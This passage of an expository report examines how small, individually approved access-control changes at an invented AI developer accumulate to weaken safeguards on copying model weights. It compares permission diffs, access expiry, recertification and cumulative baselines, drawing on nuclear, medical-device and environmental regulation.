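PolicySummarizer also has limits. Vatsa and colleagues ran it on 546 pairs of policies, each an original and an altered copy. It compared 520 pairs within the time limit and found that 126 of the alterations had no effect. It produced 340 summaries of newly allowed files, of which 298 were exact, but 25 had almost nothing in common with the true answer. For high-stakes reviews, they recommend accepting only exact matches, which would leave the reviewer with the long pattern in the other cases. The summaries also describe files rather than people. The method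 could be extended to people, which a company guarding a handful of model files would need because it mainly wants to know who can reach them.

### Testing changes on the real system

A formula can be wrong about the system it describes, because whether a request succeeds may depend on which files exist, on settings in several programs, and on checks inside the software itself. Instead of using a formula, Xiang and colleagues' ACtest method runs the real program on the real data twice, once with the old settings and once with the new ones, and lists every request whose outcome differs. The test copy can read live files but cannot alter them, and it skips slow work that comes after the access check, such as sending a large video.

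One of the faults ACtest found would have passed a review of the rules alone. An administrator added two database files to a website, along with a rule to block downloads of files ending in ".sql". One of the new files was compressed and ended in ".sql.gz", so the rule did not cover it. A diff of the rules would have shown only an added restriction, but the public could now download a database containing administrators' account details. ACtest caught this because it tested the rule together with the new files.

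ACtest found 874 newly allowed kinds of access in 193 published website packages. Xiang and colleagues judged 168 of them to be vulnerabilities and reported those for which they could find a contact. Maintainers confirmed 54 and rejected eight. Xiang and colleagues could not tell whether the other 706 kinds of access exposed anything sensitive, and people who knew the systems would have had to decide. They compared each modified package with the official one, however many edits separated the two, so the result is good evidence for comparing effects, but not specifically for doing so one edit at a time.

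ACtest can replay past requests from a log or generate every combination of user, file and action. Xiang and colleagues compared the two methods by making known changes to five working systems. Generated requests revealed every change. Replayed requests revealed 80 percent of the changes on part of Wikipedia, which had 18 years of logs, but none at a company whose log covered less than a day and a half.

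Replay would be a poor choice for model weights even with long logs, because people rarely copy weights and logs cannot contain requests that nobody has thought to make. After the repeat rule, for example, Ana could copy the weights alone, but replaying past requests would not have revealed this. Generating a request for every combination of a few dozen people, a few models and a few actions would be easy. Xiang and colleagues built ACtest for websites, though, so an AI developer would have to adapt it to its own systems.

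### Perfect diffs of the four changes

Suppose each approver at the invented company had received a flawless effective-permission diff.

| Change | What the diff would list |
|---|---|
| Night cover | Ana and Ben can approve requests to copy the weights |
| Urgent tests | Ana can submit requests to copy the weights |
| Repeats without approval | Release operators can start a repeat copy that nobody has approved |
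| Alerts on repeats rerouted | Nothing |

Every entry is true and complete, and the approvers would probably have made the same decisions. The second looks the most harmless of the non-empty entries, but both dangerous combinations depend on it. The fourth is empty because the formulas cover only requests, and receiving an alert is not a request.

Better software of the same kind would not have helped much, because each formula describes a single request by one person. Whether Ana and Ben can copy the weights without a third person depends on several requests together, so a list of individual requests cannot show it. A reader would have to combine the entry in front of her with powers Ana had gained months earlier from a different manager.

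A program could compare groups of people instead. Night cover lets 12 pairs make a first copy, each made up of a researcher and either Ana or Ben. The urgent-tests change adds five more pairs: Ana with each of the four approvers in security, and Ana with Ben. This version of the diff would have shown the research director the pair of Ana and Ben before she approved the urgent-tests change. To produce it, the program has to work out everyone's powers after the change, so the director would be reviewing the resulting state as well as the edit.

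She would still have to decide whether five more pairs were too many. Five more might seem modest, since twelve pairs could already make a first copy and a copy would still take two people. Simple headcounts present the same difficulty. A diff that adds an eleventh person to the list of people who can copy the weights looks the same as one that adds a twenty-first, although the twenty-first would exceed RAND's cap of 20. The reviewer can tell them apart only if she sees the new total and knows the cap.

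Diff programs became attractive partly because they work without such limits. Eiers and colleagues note that writing requirements by hand is slow and error-prone, and that when a policy breaks a requirement, the requirement itself may be wrong. Doing without requirements is an advantage when looking for a mistake in a single edit. But if every edit in a series is sound, a reviewer without a limit has no grounds for refusing any of them.

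*Quantitative Policy Repair for Access Control on the Cloud* (Eiers, Sankaran and Bultan, 2023), by some of the same researchers, describes a program that takes a policy, a maximum number of requests the policy may allow, and a list of requests it must keep allowing. The program tightens the policy step by step until it meets the maximum. An AI developer would want a different limit, such as the number of people who must take part in making a copy, but could apply it in much the same way.

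A supporter of careful review could accept all this and keep most of the original view. The company would write down a few limits, such as a minimum of three people to copy the weights, and give each one an owner. Approvers would handle ordinary changes as quickly as before, and a program would stop only those that crossed a limit. Anyone who needed to lower that minimum to two would have to ask its owner and give a reason. The owner might well agree, but the person asking would at least have to state openly that fewer people would be needed to copy the weights.

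## The view that access should expire and be approved again

A written limit can stop a new change, but it doesn't remove access the company has already approved. If Ana's hardware tests had lasted six weeks, she would have gone back to her usual work and kept her right to submit requests, because nobody would have had a reason to review that approval. Employees who lack a permission they need find out within minutes and complain, but they may not notice for years that they have one they don't need.

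Supporters of expiry argue that permissions pile up even when every approver does good work, because a need prompts each grant but nothing prompts its removal. They propose giving each grant an end date, after which the holder must ask again. Someone who gains ten permissions a year and loses none holds fifty after five years. If each one lasts three months, she holds two or three at a time, however long she stays.

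Expiry also works when nobody understands how the changes combine, because two grants are dangerous together only while both are in force. If Ana's right to submit requests had ended when her tests did, every copy would again have needed a researcher.

### Two ways to make access end

The older method is recertification, the periodic review of existing access rights. The permission holder's manager or the system's administrator usually does the review, and the company files the results for its auditors. Groll (2025), in *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management*, notes that auditors often require these reviews, but that the reviews take a lot of time and improve security only if people do them carefully.

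Under control AC-6(7) in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security and privacy controls from the American standards agency NIST, an organisation reviews the privileges of certain users at a set interval and reassigns or removes those that no longer fit its needs. STIG Viewer's *Review of User Privileges* reprints NIST's explanation that the need for a privilege can change along with the organisation's work, its technology or the threats it faces. NIST lets each organisation choose the interval and the users. The software company GitLab, for example, reviews privileged users every quarter and all users once a year on its top tier of systems, according to its *Access Review Procedure*.

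The newer method is time-limited access on request, which the researcher in the first example used for her fourteen days. Anthropic, for example, gives staff access to its weights for limited periods. The main difference from recertification is that access ends unless somebody asks to renew it, whereas in most recertifications somebody has to decide to remove it. The person who has to ask is also the one who knows whether she still needs the access.

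### How much access builds up

Nobody has a good count of unneeded access across organisations, because counting it would mean checking every permission against what its holder's job requires. For *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (2024), Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues asked ten specialists in Germany, each with at least five years' experience, to estimate the share of access that was unneeded in medium-sized and large organisations. Their average estimate was 22.8 percent. The specialists broadly agreed, but their job is to find and remove such access.

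In *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* (identity and access management), Kern (2026) describes an attempt to find unneeded access at a large maker of pharmaceutical technology. The company managed 35,559 digital identities and 420,387 permissions through 13,801 roles. Kern and his colleagues had no list of what access each person should have, so they used the company's logs of what changed when people moved to a new job. A program searched the logs for regular patterns, such as a role that people nearly always gain or lose when they join a particular department.

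They picked 20 patterns that held in at least 95 percent of cases, and found 1,157 instances of someone holding a role that they should not have under those patterns. The company's experts checked a selection and confirmed that it included likely cases of excess access. They did not have time to check the rest, so nobody knows how many of the 1,157 were excess access. The figure could be too high, because an unusual role may be a legitimate exception. It probably understates excess access across the whole company, though, since 20 patterns can cover only a small part of what 13,801 roles allow.

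Kern expects a person's permissions to be most accurate just after hiring, before others accumulate. He lists other reasons why access rules get worse with age, including faulty edits, rules that no longer match people's jobs, and a habit of granting too much initially. Expiry would help with all of these except the last, because the new grant would be as broad as the old one.

### What reviewers do with the list

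Groll reports a study with Kern and others of one real recertification at a European company that had more than 15,000 employees and ran such reviews every quarter. In this round, 855 reviewers had to make 71,464 decisions, an average of 84 each.

| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 67,116 | 93.9% |
| Remove | 887 | 1.2% |
| None made | 3,461 | 4.8% |

Baumer and colleagues compare the 1.2 percent with the fifth or more that their specialists expect to be excessive, and conclude that reviewers remove far too little. The comparison is a little unfair, because a company that reviews access every quarter may have removed much of the excess in earlier rounds, in which case a low removal rate would be a good result.

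Better evidence comes from checking individual decisions. Groll and his colleagues trained a separate model on each reviewer's choices, then had the models vote on other reviewers' decisions, giving more weight to models trained on similar cases. They applied this method to one large system, where reviewers had kept 34,744 permissions and removed 383. The researchers set the program to flag only the most suspicious "keep" decisions. It flagged 33, and experts at the companies involved confirmed that 30 were wrong. The review therefore missed at least 30 errors, but nobody checked the unflagged decisions, so the error rate is unknown.

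In four of the flagged decisions, a system administrator kept permissions for two people who had left the company within the past month. She had not heard that they had left. Their manager knew, and he marked the permissions on his own list for removal. In other cases, reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too hastily. Dividing the list among reviewers makes it manageable, but one reviewer may not learn what another knows.

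Baumer and colleagues ran an experiment in which they knew every correct answer. They gave 102 students, mostly of business informatics and IT security, a one-page description of an invented marketing department and 160 permissions to review. Half of the permissions were excessive, and the page contained enough information to sort them all correctly. The average review took 22 minutes, or about eight seconds per decision. Going by the reported averages, students left about 19 of the 80 excessive permissions in place and wrongly removed about nine of the 80 that people needed.

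This is a fairly good result for eight seconds' thought, but real reviewers have a harder job. They rarely have a page that settles every case, and they have reasons to say yes. A reviewer who removes a permission that a colleague needs gets an immediate complaint and takes the blame alone, whereas nobody notices if she keeps an excessive one, and she shares responsibility for it with everyone who approved it before her. The students faced neither pressure, yet those who started with no answers filled in kept 58 percent of the permissions, when 50 percent would have been right. Baumer and colleagues suspect a bias towards leaving things as they are, though the experiment did not test for the cause.

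The study did test whether a different default would help. A third of the students found every permission already marked "keep", and another third found every one marked "remove". With "remove" as the default, students removed about 77 permissions on average, compared with 68 when nothing was marked. They were no more accurate, though, and if anything they removed more permissions that people needed. Two students accepted the default for all 160 permissions. This bears directly on the case for expiry, because a stricter default removes more access without making the person deciding any better informed.

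Better review interfaces have also had mixed results. In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed people about how they carry out access reviews, then designed a review program called AuthzMap. They compared it with two commercial products in a study of 340 participants. According to the abstract, people worked more efficiently with AuthzMap in five of seven scenarios, but were more accurate in only one task and less accurate in another.

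Most of the recent figures come from one group of researchers at the University of Regensburg. Baumer, Groll and Kern all have ties to Nexis, a company that sells access review software and benefits if reviews look both necessary and badly done. They published the data from the student experiment, and their results do not especially favor their own remedy. But independent confirmation would be valuable, because Kern knew of no work outside this group that measured whether review decisions were correct.

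The quality of the reviews matters a lot over time. Suppose each year leaves an employee with ten more permissions that she no longer needs. If a yearly review catches three quarters of the excess, roughly the students' rate, she will have at most about three left after each review. If it catches a tenth, the number climbs slowly towards 90. Supporters of time-limited access can fairly reply that an end date removes all the excess permissions, at least until somebody asks for a renewal.

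### What would have ended at the invented company

Recertification and expiry both act on permissions that people hold. Only two of the four changes at the invented company gave anybody a permission.

| Change | On the list for recertification? | What would expire |
|---|---|---|
| Night cover | Yes, under Ana and Ben | Their approver role |
| Urgent tests | Yes, under Ana | Her right to submit requests |
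| Repeats without approval | No | Nothing |
| Alerts on repeats rerouted | No | Nothing |

The repeat rule removed a step from a procedure and was not assigned to any person, so no manager would find it on a list of her staff's permissions. A second NIST control, AC-2(7), comes closer to covering it. Under this control, as given in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, organisations monitor changes to privileged roles as well as who holds them. But the repeat rule did not change any role either, only the conditions under which someone in an existing role could act.

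The two changes that appear on the list might also survive. If Ana still works nights and still runs hardware tests, an honest reviewer will say she needs both permissions, and an honest approver will renew them. Expiry is a good remedy for privilege creep, in which people keep access they once needed because nobody removed it, but at the invented company the danger came from access that people were using.

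Time-limited access can also make the rules look safer than they are. There may be times when nobody at the company holds any power over the weights, and a report on current access would list no one. But if Ana and Ben are eligible for the roles they need, and each can approve the other's request to activate them, the two could copy the weights within an hour. A useful count of the smallest sufficient group therefore has to account for access people could get by asking each other.

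Expiry can also fail when someone holds the same permission in two ways, for example through her team and through an old project. When the project role ends, she keeps the permission through her team. Kern worked with a financial company that had 7,344 users and 290,914 permissions, where such duplicates were common enough to justify cleaning them up. In a simulation, he and his colleagues removed about 22 percent of the redundant grants.

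Neither method checks what two people can do together. The person filling in the form considers whether Ana needs to approve requests, and perhaps Ben's manager considers the same question about Ben. Companies usually handle dangerous combinations through separate rules. Kern and his colleagues interviewed seven managers of such rules at six companies. Five of the companies sorted permissions into classes, such as making loans and approving them, and listed which classes no one person may hold together. At one financial company, 14 classes and 32 forbidden pairings expanded into 12,295 individual prohibitions, too many for a reviewer to keep in mind while working through a list, so a program has to check them. Each prohibition covers only what one person holds, so none of them would prevent Ana from having one half of a dangerous pair while Ben has the other.

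Renewals bring back some of the problems of recertification. A three-month exception that someone renews three times lasts a year. The person approving the third renewal sees an arrangement that has worked for nine months without trouble, that colleagues have approved three times, and that somebody is still using. Asking for a written reason may not slow her down much. Baumer and colleagues interviewed a specialist who had once made reviewers add a note to each decision, and one reviewer typed question marks into every box.

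### Letting the rules expire as well

Defenders of expiry can answer much of this by applying it more widely. Eligibility can have an end date, and so can an exception or a change to a procedure. The line that made the evaluations team eligible to run code on the weights would then look like this:

```
  role: run-code-on-weights
  eligible:
    - group: interpretability
    - group: evaluations
      until: 31 March
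  max_duration: 14 days
```

On 1 April the forty people in that group would lose their eligibility unless somebody had proposed the line again. The invented company could likewise have made the repeat rule a three-month trial, after which every copy would again need approval. Alerts about repeats would then have started going to the auditors again on a fixed date, even if nobody remembered why they had gone elsewhere.

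End dates work only for changes that loosen the rules. If the denial that stops researchers from moving files off the research computers had an end date and nobody remembered to renew it, everyone could move files off them. The company would therefore have to sort its changes into those that widen access and those that narrow it. An effective-permission diff can do most of this sorting, but some edits do both, like the one that stopped a contractor from exporting results and let an employee do so. Such an edit would have to be split in two, with an end date only on the part that widens access.

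The end dates are settings that people can edit. Researchers whose work keeps stopping after fourteen days will ask for thirty, and later for ninety. Each extension is easy to justify because it gives no new person access and no one new powers, but enough extensions make the access effectively permanent.

The amount of work depends heavily on how much access the company tries to review. At the students' pace of eight seconds per decision, the European company's 71,464 decisions would take about 160 hours a quarter. At five minutes each, which is reasonable if the reviewer has to ask somebody, they would take nearly 6,000 hours, or the full-time work of a dozen people. Reviewing access to model weights would take far less time. RAND's caps of 20, 50 and 100 people add up to 170 if nobody is on two lists. Renewing each person's access every month would mean 2,040 decisions a year, or 170 hours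 at five minutes each. An AI developer could manage that for its most capable models even if it could not do the same for every shared folder.

The harm from interruptions is harder to estimate. If Ana's approver role lapses at midnight during a large transfer, the transfer stalls until morning, which is the problem night cover was meant to solve. The company could warn people a week ahead, or keep an emergency route that alerts somebody outside the team. But many people will ignore the warnings, and one of the specialists said some employees filter such emails and never look at them again.

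Managers may not hear about the trouble that expiring access causes. *How users bypass access control*, a study of 118 people at a multinational company, starts from the observation that the people who make security decisions often don't see problems with access. If employees borrow a colleague's login because their own access keeps lapsing, the records will show short grants while actual access is less controlled than before. Giving each person a hardware key for access to model weights makes such borrowing harder, so short grants are probably safer there than on ordinary office systems.

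Expiry dates also affect what an approver can see. If night cover, the urgent tests and the repeat rule each expire three months after they began, they will come up for renewal separately, before different managers, just as they did originally. The company could instead have every loosening that affects copying expire on the same day and send the renewals to one person. She could see all three at once and ask what they allow Ana and Ben to do together. But if all three had been in force the quarter before, renewing them would look like no change unless she also had the rules from before the first one.

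## The view that changes should be counted against a fixed baseline

Supporters of a fixed baseline would give every reviewer an old copy of the rules. A *baseline* is the version against which a company measures later changes. An ordinary diff uses the version just before the change, so everything the company has already approved counts as normal. If the list of people who can run code on the weights grows by two names a quarter, every quarterly diff shows two more people. After ten years, 80 people have joined the list, but no reviewer has seen that number, however carefully they read, because each diff correctly showed only the latest two additions.

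A *cumulative diff* shows what today's rules allow that the baseline did not, and what the baseline allowed that today's rules forbid. The programs that compute an ordinary effective-permission diff can produce it. They normally search for requests, or groups of people, that satisfy the new rules but not the old ones. For a cumulative diff, they use today's rules as the new rules and the baseline as the old ones.

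The baseline also helps a company that never wrote down a limit, like the invented one. A reviewer who sees that the number was three in January and is two now can ask whether anybody meant to change it.

### Why adding up the steps goes wrong

The company can't get the total by adding up the diffs it already has for each change if some changes remove rights. Suppose someone gains permission to export results in January, loses it in March and regains it in June. The records show two gains and a loss, so a tally of gains counts her twice, while the cumulative diff lists her once.

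Adding up the changes' separate effects also gives the wrong total when the changes interact. Compared with the original rules, night cover by itself creates 12 pairs of people who can make a first copy of the weights, and the urgent-tests change by itself creates four. Together they create 17, and the extra pair is Ana and Ben. Neither the urgent-tests change nor the repeat rule by itself adds anyone who can make a repeat copy alone, but together they add Ana.

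Recording how many pairs each change adds when it takes effect solves only part of the problem. The company would record 12 new pairs for night cover and five for urgent tests, which correctly gives 17. But if it later ends night cover and subtracts those 12 pairs, it will count five remaining pairs when there are only four, because ending night cover also stops Ana and Ben from making a first copy together. To get the right answer, the program has to compare the two complete sets of rules.

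### One page for the four changes

In winter, somebody asks the head of audit to send the alerts about repeat copies to Ana and Ben. The ordinary diff for this change is empty, but a cumulative summary might look like this:

```
COPYING MODEL WEIGHTS: changes since the baseline of 1 January

1 January   If approved
Fewest people for a first copy               3        2
Fewest people for a repeat copy              3        1 (Ana)
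Pairs who can make a first copy              0        17
  of these, entirely in infrastructure       0        1 (Ana, Ben)
People outside infrastructure who
  hear about a repeat copy                   3        0
People with any part in copying              14       14

Fewest people if withdrawn
Changes included                         First copy   Repeat
Spring   Night cover                         2           1
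Summer   Urgent tests                        2           2
Autumn   Repeats without approval            2           2
Winter   Alerts rerouted (proposed)          2           1
```

The head of audit can now see that she would be removing the only outside notice of copies that one person can make alone. She may still think Ana and Ben should judge failed transfers, but she could send them the alerts and also keep one auditor on the list.

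The lower half shows which changes the company could reverse to stop Ana from acting alone. Reversing only one change would not bring the number back to three.

Somebody has to choose the rows. The one about alerts appears only because its designer thought of alerts as a protection.

### Floors, caps and allowances

Reporting the numbers does not prevent any change, so supporters also set limits on them. The simplest is a *floor* on the smallest sufficient group, such as the minimum of three people that a supporter of careful review might also accept. A floor of three needs no baseline, since a program can check it using only today's rules. It also detects rules that were already bad when counting began. If Ana could already copy the weights by herself on 1 January and still can, a cumulative diff would show no change, but the rules would fail the floor check.

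A floor on the number of people needed to make a first copy doesn't limit how many groups can make one. Once the company has accepted a floor of two, the floor allows 17 pairs as well as one. A *cap* on new routes would limit that number. A route is a group of people who can make a copy together and who must all take part. With a cap of 15 new two-person routes, night cover would pass with 12, and the urgent-tests change would fail because it brings the total to 17.

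The cap has to count new routes, not the change in the total. Under the original rules, any researcher, any approver and any operator could make a first copy together, which gives 96 routes of three people. After the four changes, there are 17 routes of two people and 48 of three, or 65 altogether. The total falls by about a third because once a pair can act without a third person, larger groups containing that pair no longer count as routes.

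An *allowance* lets small changes through quickly until they reach a set total, then requires a full review of all of them together. If the invented company had required a full review at every third change that loosened its copying rules, the third change, the repeat rule, would have triggered one. The reviewer would have considered it alongside night cover and the urgent tests, and seen that Ana would soon be able to act alone. This trigger is crude because a minor extension counts as much as a major exception. A company could weight changes differently, but it would then have to justify the weights.

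### Nuclear plants

Three American regulatory systems have long had to deal with many small changes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, lets a plant's operator make some changes without asking. Under Section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator must get approval first if, for example, a change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency or consequences of an accident described in the plant's safety report. The operator compares each change with the safety report as amended by all the changes since its last update, so the baseline moves every time.

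When the NRC (1999) adopted the present wording, it explained that an increase in radiation dose is minimal if it is no more than a tenth of the gap between the current calculated dose and the legal limit. In one of its examples, an accident with nuclear fuel would give a person at the edge of the site a thyroid dose of 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose), and the limit is 300 rem. A change that raises the calculated dose to 65 rem needs approval, because the increase is 40 rem and a tenth of the gap is 27.5 rem.

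But the operator could reach 65 rem in two separate changes without approval. The first might raise the dose from 25 to 45 and the second from 45 to 65, since each uses less than a tenth of the gap at the time. A separate guideline of 75 rem for this kind of accident would stop the dose from rising much further. For an accident with no such guideline, seven changes of the largest permitted size would take the dose from 25 to about 168 rem, over half of the way to the limit. Further changes would raise the dose by smaller and smaller amounts but never to 300, because each may use only a tenth of the gap between the new baseline and that fixed limit.

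The moving baseline also penalises caution. Some commenters on the draft rule pointed out that an operator who lowers a dose may need approval to raise it again, but would not have needed approval if the dose had never been lowered. The same problem faces a team that gives up access it may want back. If each change counts in full, regaining that access later counts against the team, whereas a cumulative diff would show that the team has only returned to where it started.

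Doses are expressed as numbers, but operators sometimes judge the probability of an accident in words. Travers (1999), in *Plans for Final Rule*, told the commissioners that nobody can in practice tell "minimal" from "negligible" in those cases, and that NRC staff had failed to find a general figure for a minimal increase in probability. The NRC also lets operators disregard an increase too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in the estimate. Dozens of such increases could add up to a real one that the record would not show. This is less of a problem for access to model weights, because a program can count people and access routes exactly.

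In the best-known failure, the baseline itself was wrong. In 1995 it emerged that Millstone Unit 1 had refuelled in a way that its safety report did not cover, which raised doubts about the whole system of allowing changes without approval (NRC, 1997). In another paper the same year, the NRC (1997) reported that the utility had found errors and omissions in the safety report. The utility's procedure for updating the report would not have kept it accurate even if staff had followed it exactly. An AI developer could make the same mistake by using its written policy as the baseline when its computers enforce something else. It should instead record what access the system actually allows on the day the baseline is set, including group memberships and exceptions.

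Regulatory Guide 1.174 sets numerical guidelines for changes that do go to the regulator with a calculation of risk. The main measure is the chance per year that a reactor's core suffers damage. The NRC will consider an increase of less than one in a million without a calculation of the plant's total risk, unless there are signs that the total is well above one in 10,000. It will consider an increase between one in a million and one in 100,000 only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below one in 10,000, and it would not normally consider anything larger. A hundred increases of just under one in a million would nearly add up to the guideline for the total, so the guide calls for tracking the cumulative effect of changes when making decisions. An operator whose figures approach the guidelines should report the effect of earlier changes and the trend in risk.

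The guide also limits how far an improvement can offset a loosening. Operators may submit several changes together, but they have to assess each change as well as the whole package, and they may not use a lower risk from unlikely events to justify a higher risk from likely ones. An AI developer needs a similar rule. Otherwise a manager could cut ten people from the access list and, in the same request, let one of the remaining people act alone. The request would look like a tightening because fewer people would have access.

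### Medical devices

For many kinds of medical device, the manufacturer must submit a notification, called a 510(k), to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. After the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears the device, the manufacturer has to decide whether each later change to its materials, parts or label needs a new 510(k). A change needs one if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in what the device is for.

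FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) tells manufacturers to compare each changed device with the version in their most recently cleared 510(k), however many changes they have made since. They should submit a new 510(k) when the cumulative effect crosses the threshold for submission, even if the latest change is trivial. Until then, they record each change and their reasons. When they make several changes at once, they should assess each change separately and all of them together.

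This is the closest precedent for the fixed baseline, and its reset rule is the most useful part. The manufacturer cannot move the baseline without a new clearance. The new 510(k) must cover the changes that triggered it, and should also describe smaller changes since the last clearance if they affect anything that the first 510(k) would have described. For example, it should include a reworded warning but not a new resistor on a circuit board. FDA therefore sees much of the accumulated change before the modified device becomes the new baseline.

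The guidance is not binding, and the manufacturer makes the first judgement about its own device. A device can also drift over several clearances, because FDA compares changes only with the last cleared version. It is hard to say how often either weakness has led to harm. The clearest setback was political. According to the law firm Sidley (2017), FDA tried to update its older guidance in 2011, manufacturers protested that the new version would enormously increase the number of submissions, and Congress had it withdrawn the following year. A threshold that sends too many changes to full review may be withdrawn because the companies subject to it object.

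### Environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, and to prepare a full environmental impact statement if those effects are likely to be significant. For decades, regulations from the White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) directed agencies to consider cumulative impacts, meaning a project's effects combined with those of other past, present and expected projects. For example, one new road through a wetland may do little damage, but ten could destroy it.

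These reviews don't formally reset the baseline, but each one usually describes the environment as it stands, so the damage from the first nine roads can become part of the starting point unless the agency looks further back. The duty to look back has proved easy to change. CEQ's original 1978 regulations defined cumulative impacts, and a 2020 rewrite dropped the definition. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* records that a later rule restored it, before CEQ revoked all its NEPA regulations in February 2025.

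CEQ's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the revocation final in January 2026. According to Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026), the revocation followed a presidential order and a 2024 court decision that CEQ had no authority to issue binding NEPA regulations. The Act is still law, and according to the law firm Pillsbury, each agency's own procedures are now the main framework for applying it. Agencies can still study cumulative effects, but no government-wide regulation requires them to.

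Some agencies have gone further. Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* reports that in February 2026 the Department of the Interior rescinded more than 80 percent of its own NEPA regulations, including the requirement to analyse cumulative impacts. Its policies are now in a handbook, which it could issue without formal rulemaking. A company that puts its cumulative count in an internal policy faces a similar risk, because whoever controls the policy could end the counting by editing it.

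| | Baseline | What triggers a fuller review | When the baseline moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants (section 50.59) | Safety report, with all changes so far | More than a minimal increase in risk or harm | At every change |
| Medical devices | Device as last cleared | Cumulative effect that could be significant | At each new clearance |
| Environmental review | Usually present conditions | Significant effects | In effect, at every review |

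None of the three rules keeps its original baseline forever. This counts somewhat against the strictest version of the view, though the reason may be practical, since a regulator in the 1970s could not recompute a plant's whole history in seconds. The existence of these rules shows that regulators expect small changes to add up, but it is much weaker evidence that counting them prevents accidents.

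### Growth uses up the allowance

A successful AI developer hires people, opens data centres and trains more models, all of which widen access for good reasons. At the invented company after the four changes, each new researcher can make a first copy with Ana or with Ben, which adds two routes. Five hires would use up an allowance of ten routes, even though no rule had changed. Every later change would then need a full review, and the company would either slow down or start raising the allowance routinely.

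The number of routes grows much faster than the staff. If the company had kept its original rules and doubled all three groups, the 96 routes would have become 768, yet making a copy would still have required three people from three departments. This would have counted as a serious loosening under a cap on all new routes, but not under a floor or a cap on only those routes with fewer people than the baseline required. Those two limits therefore work better than limits on totals when a company grows.

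For headcounts, the company could agree a planned increase in advance, such as ten more people when a new data centre opens, and count only unplanned additions against the allowance. Growth would then be debated all at once, and the person responsible for security could object before anybody was hired. However, managers would also be tempted to ask for a larger increase than they need.

### The baseline goes out of date

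Three years after a company sets its baseline, half the people named in it may have left. The teams may have new names, and the company may have replaced the model whose weights the rules protected with one hosted on a system that did not exist when counting began. A list of all changes since the baseline would then show nearly everything as new, and a reviewer would be right to skip it.

The company can postpone this by recording protections as well as names. "A copy takes at least three people from at least two departments, and somebody outside infrastructure hears about it" still makes sense after a reorganisation, as long as someone tracks which team now belongs where. A new model can inherit the protections of the one it replaces. But if the procedure itself changes, for example because a machine takes over the operator's part in copying, someone has to judge what counts as equivalent,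 and a generous judgement could loosen the rules considerably.

At some point it makes sense to reset the baseline to a newer version of the rules. A reset is harmless after a thorough review of the whole set of rules, but dangerous when done instead of one. Suppose the invented company resets its baseline every January as part of its annual tidying up. The next summary will list a repeat copy as taking one person both at the baseline and now, so any change made before the reset will not appear.

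### Who may reset it

If the baseline is a setting in the same files as the access rules, the change that erases a year of drift could be as small as this:

```
- baseline: rules of 1 January 2025
+ baseline: rules of 1 January 2026
```

It gives nobody any permission, so its effective-permission diff is empty. An engineer could describe it accurately as routine maintenance.

Somebody can get the same result without changing the date. If a program stops counting contractors as people with access, the summary looks better even though the rules haven't changed. The NRC similarly worried that an operator might revise its safety analysis, then make a change that passed only under the revised analysis. It therefore treats a new method of evaluation as a change in its own right. The new method usually needs approval unless its results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already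 approved it for that use. An AI developer could likewise require approval for any edit to the list of powers, the definition of a route or the program that counts them.

The usual reply to the problem of resets is to let only a separate body approve them, as the FDA does for medical devices. In a company, this might be a board committee or an outside auditor. People who benefit from a reset could still request one, but only this body could approve it. It would receive a full summary of the cumulative changes since the old baseline along with the new rules, and it would name each loosening and accept or reverse it.

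This mostly shifts the problem, because a board committee that meets four times a year will depend on the company's staff to explain what the numbers mean. After Millstone, investigators raised concerns about how much the NRC had relied on information from the plants it regulated, even though it has its own engineers. A committee also can't be more independent than the people who appoint it. Still, it would have to accept the drift knowingly, and its decision would be on record.

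Supporters have a second reply, which relies less on anybody's independence. The company can keep several baselines at once. A reset then adds a new starting point and leaves the old ones in place. Nuclear operators already have to keep records of changes to a plant until its licence ends, and a few text files and membership lists take up far less space. Suppose 20 people could run code on the weights at first, and the list grew by two a quarter for three years:

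| Compared with | People then | People now | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter | 42 | 44 | 2 |
| Last yearly review | 36 | 44 | 8 |
| First baseline | 20 | 44 | 24 |

A reviewer who has only the top row sees almost nothing. The middle row suits an allowance because it covers changes that nobody has yet reviewed together. The bottom row shows what the yearly resets would otherwise hide. More rows also give the company more numbers to explain away, so it needs to say in advance which row each limit applies to. It might apply its floor to today's rules, whatever the baseline, and its allowance to changes since the last full review.

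Using several baselines can still miss slow growth. An allowance of ten people a year would never have triggered a full review at this company, which added only eight. The bottom row would have grown every quarter, but it is hard to set a limit on it. A growing company will soon exceed a low limit for good reasons, while a high one can let the drift continue for years. However, the list grew in all twelve quarters, and someone looking at the changes in order could have noticed this pattern long before any total looked alarming.

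## The view that the trend itself should raise an alarm

The list of people who can run code on the weights has 44 names and is growing by two a quarter, so it would not reach RAND's cap of 100 for another seven years. Supporters of a trend alarm want a program to detect the steady growth and trigger a review long before then.

The best argument for this view is that a limit has no effect until somebody reaches it. By then the company has approved dozens of changes, and people have built their work around them. A reviewer who checks the list after one year has to reconsider eight people's access, instead of eighty at the limit. Whoever sets a limit also has to know in advance how much access is too much, which is hard in a growing company, whereas a steady change in one direction is worth reviewing at almost any level.

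Some evidence suggests that the history of access contains warnings that a single snapshot lacks. In *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, Parisel (2026) studied the accounts that software uses to log in to other software at one large organisation on Microsoft's cloud, using about 100 snapshots of their permissions taken over a year. Some accounts' permissions moved in cycles. An account that could only read files one day might regularly pass through full ownership, so an audit done on a day when it had few permissions would underrate its risk. Parisel looked for *ratchets*, which are cycles with at least one step that no single step reverses. In the largest group of accounts tested, short windows of 15 to 21 snapshots flagged a lasting ratchet 288 times, and longer windows confirmed 282 of these. The short windows missed between 20% and 30% of the lasting ratchets.

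These results are probably too favorable, because the short and long windows came from the same data. Parisel did not test whether ratchets lead to security incidents, and thinks such cycles are rare among human staff.

### Six measures to follow
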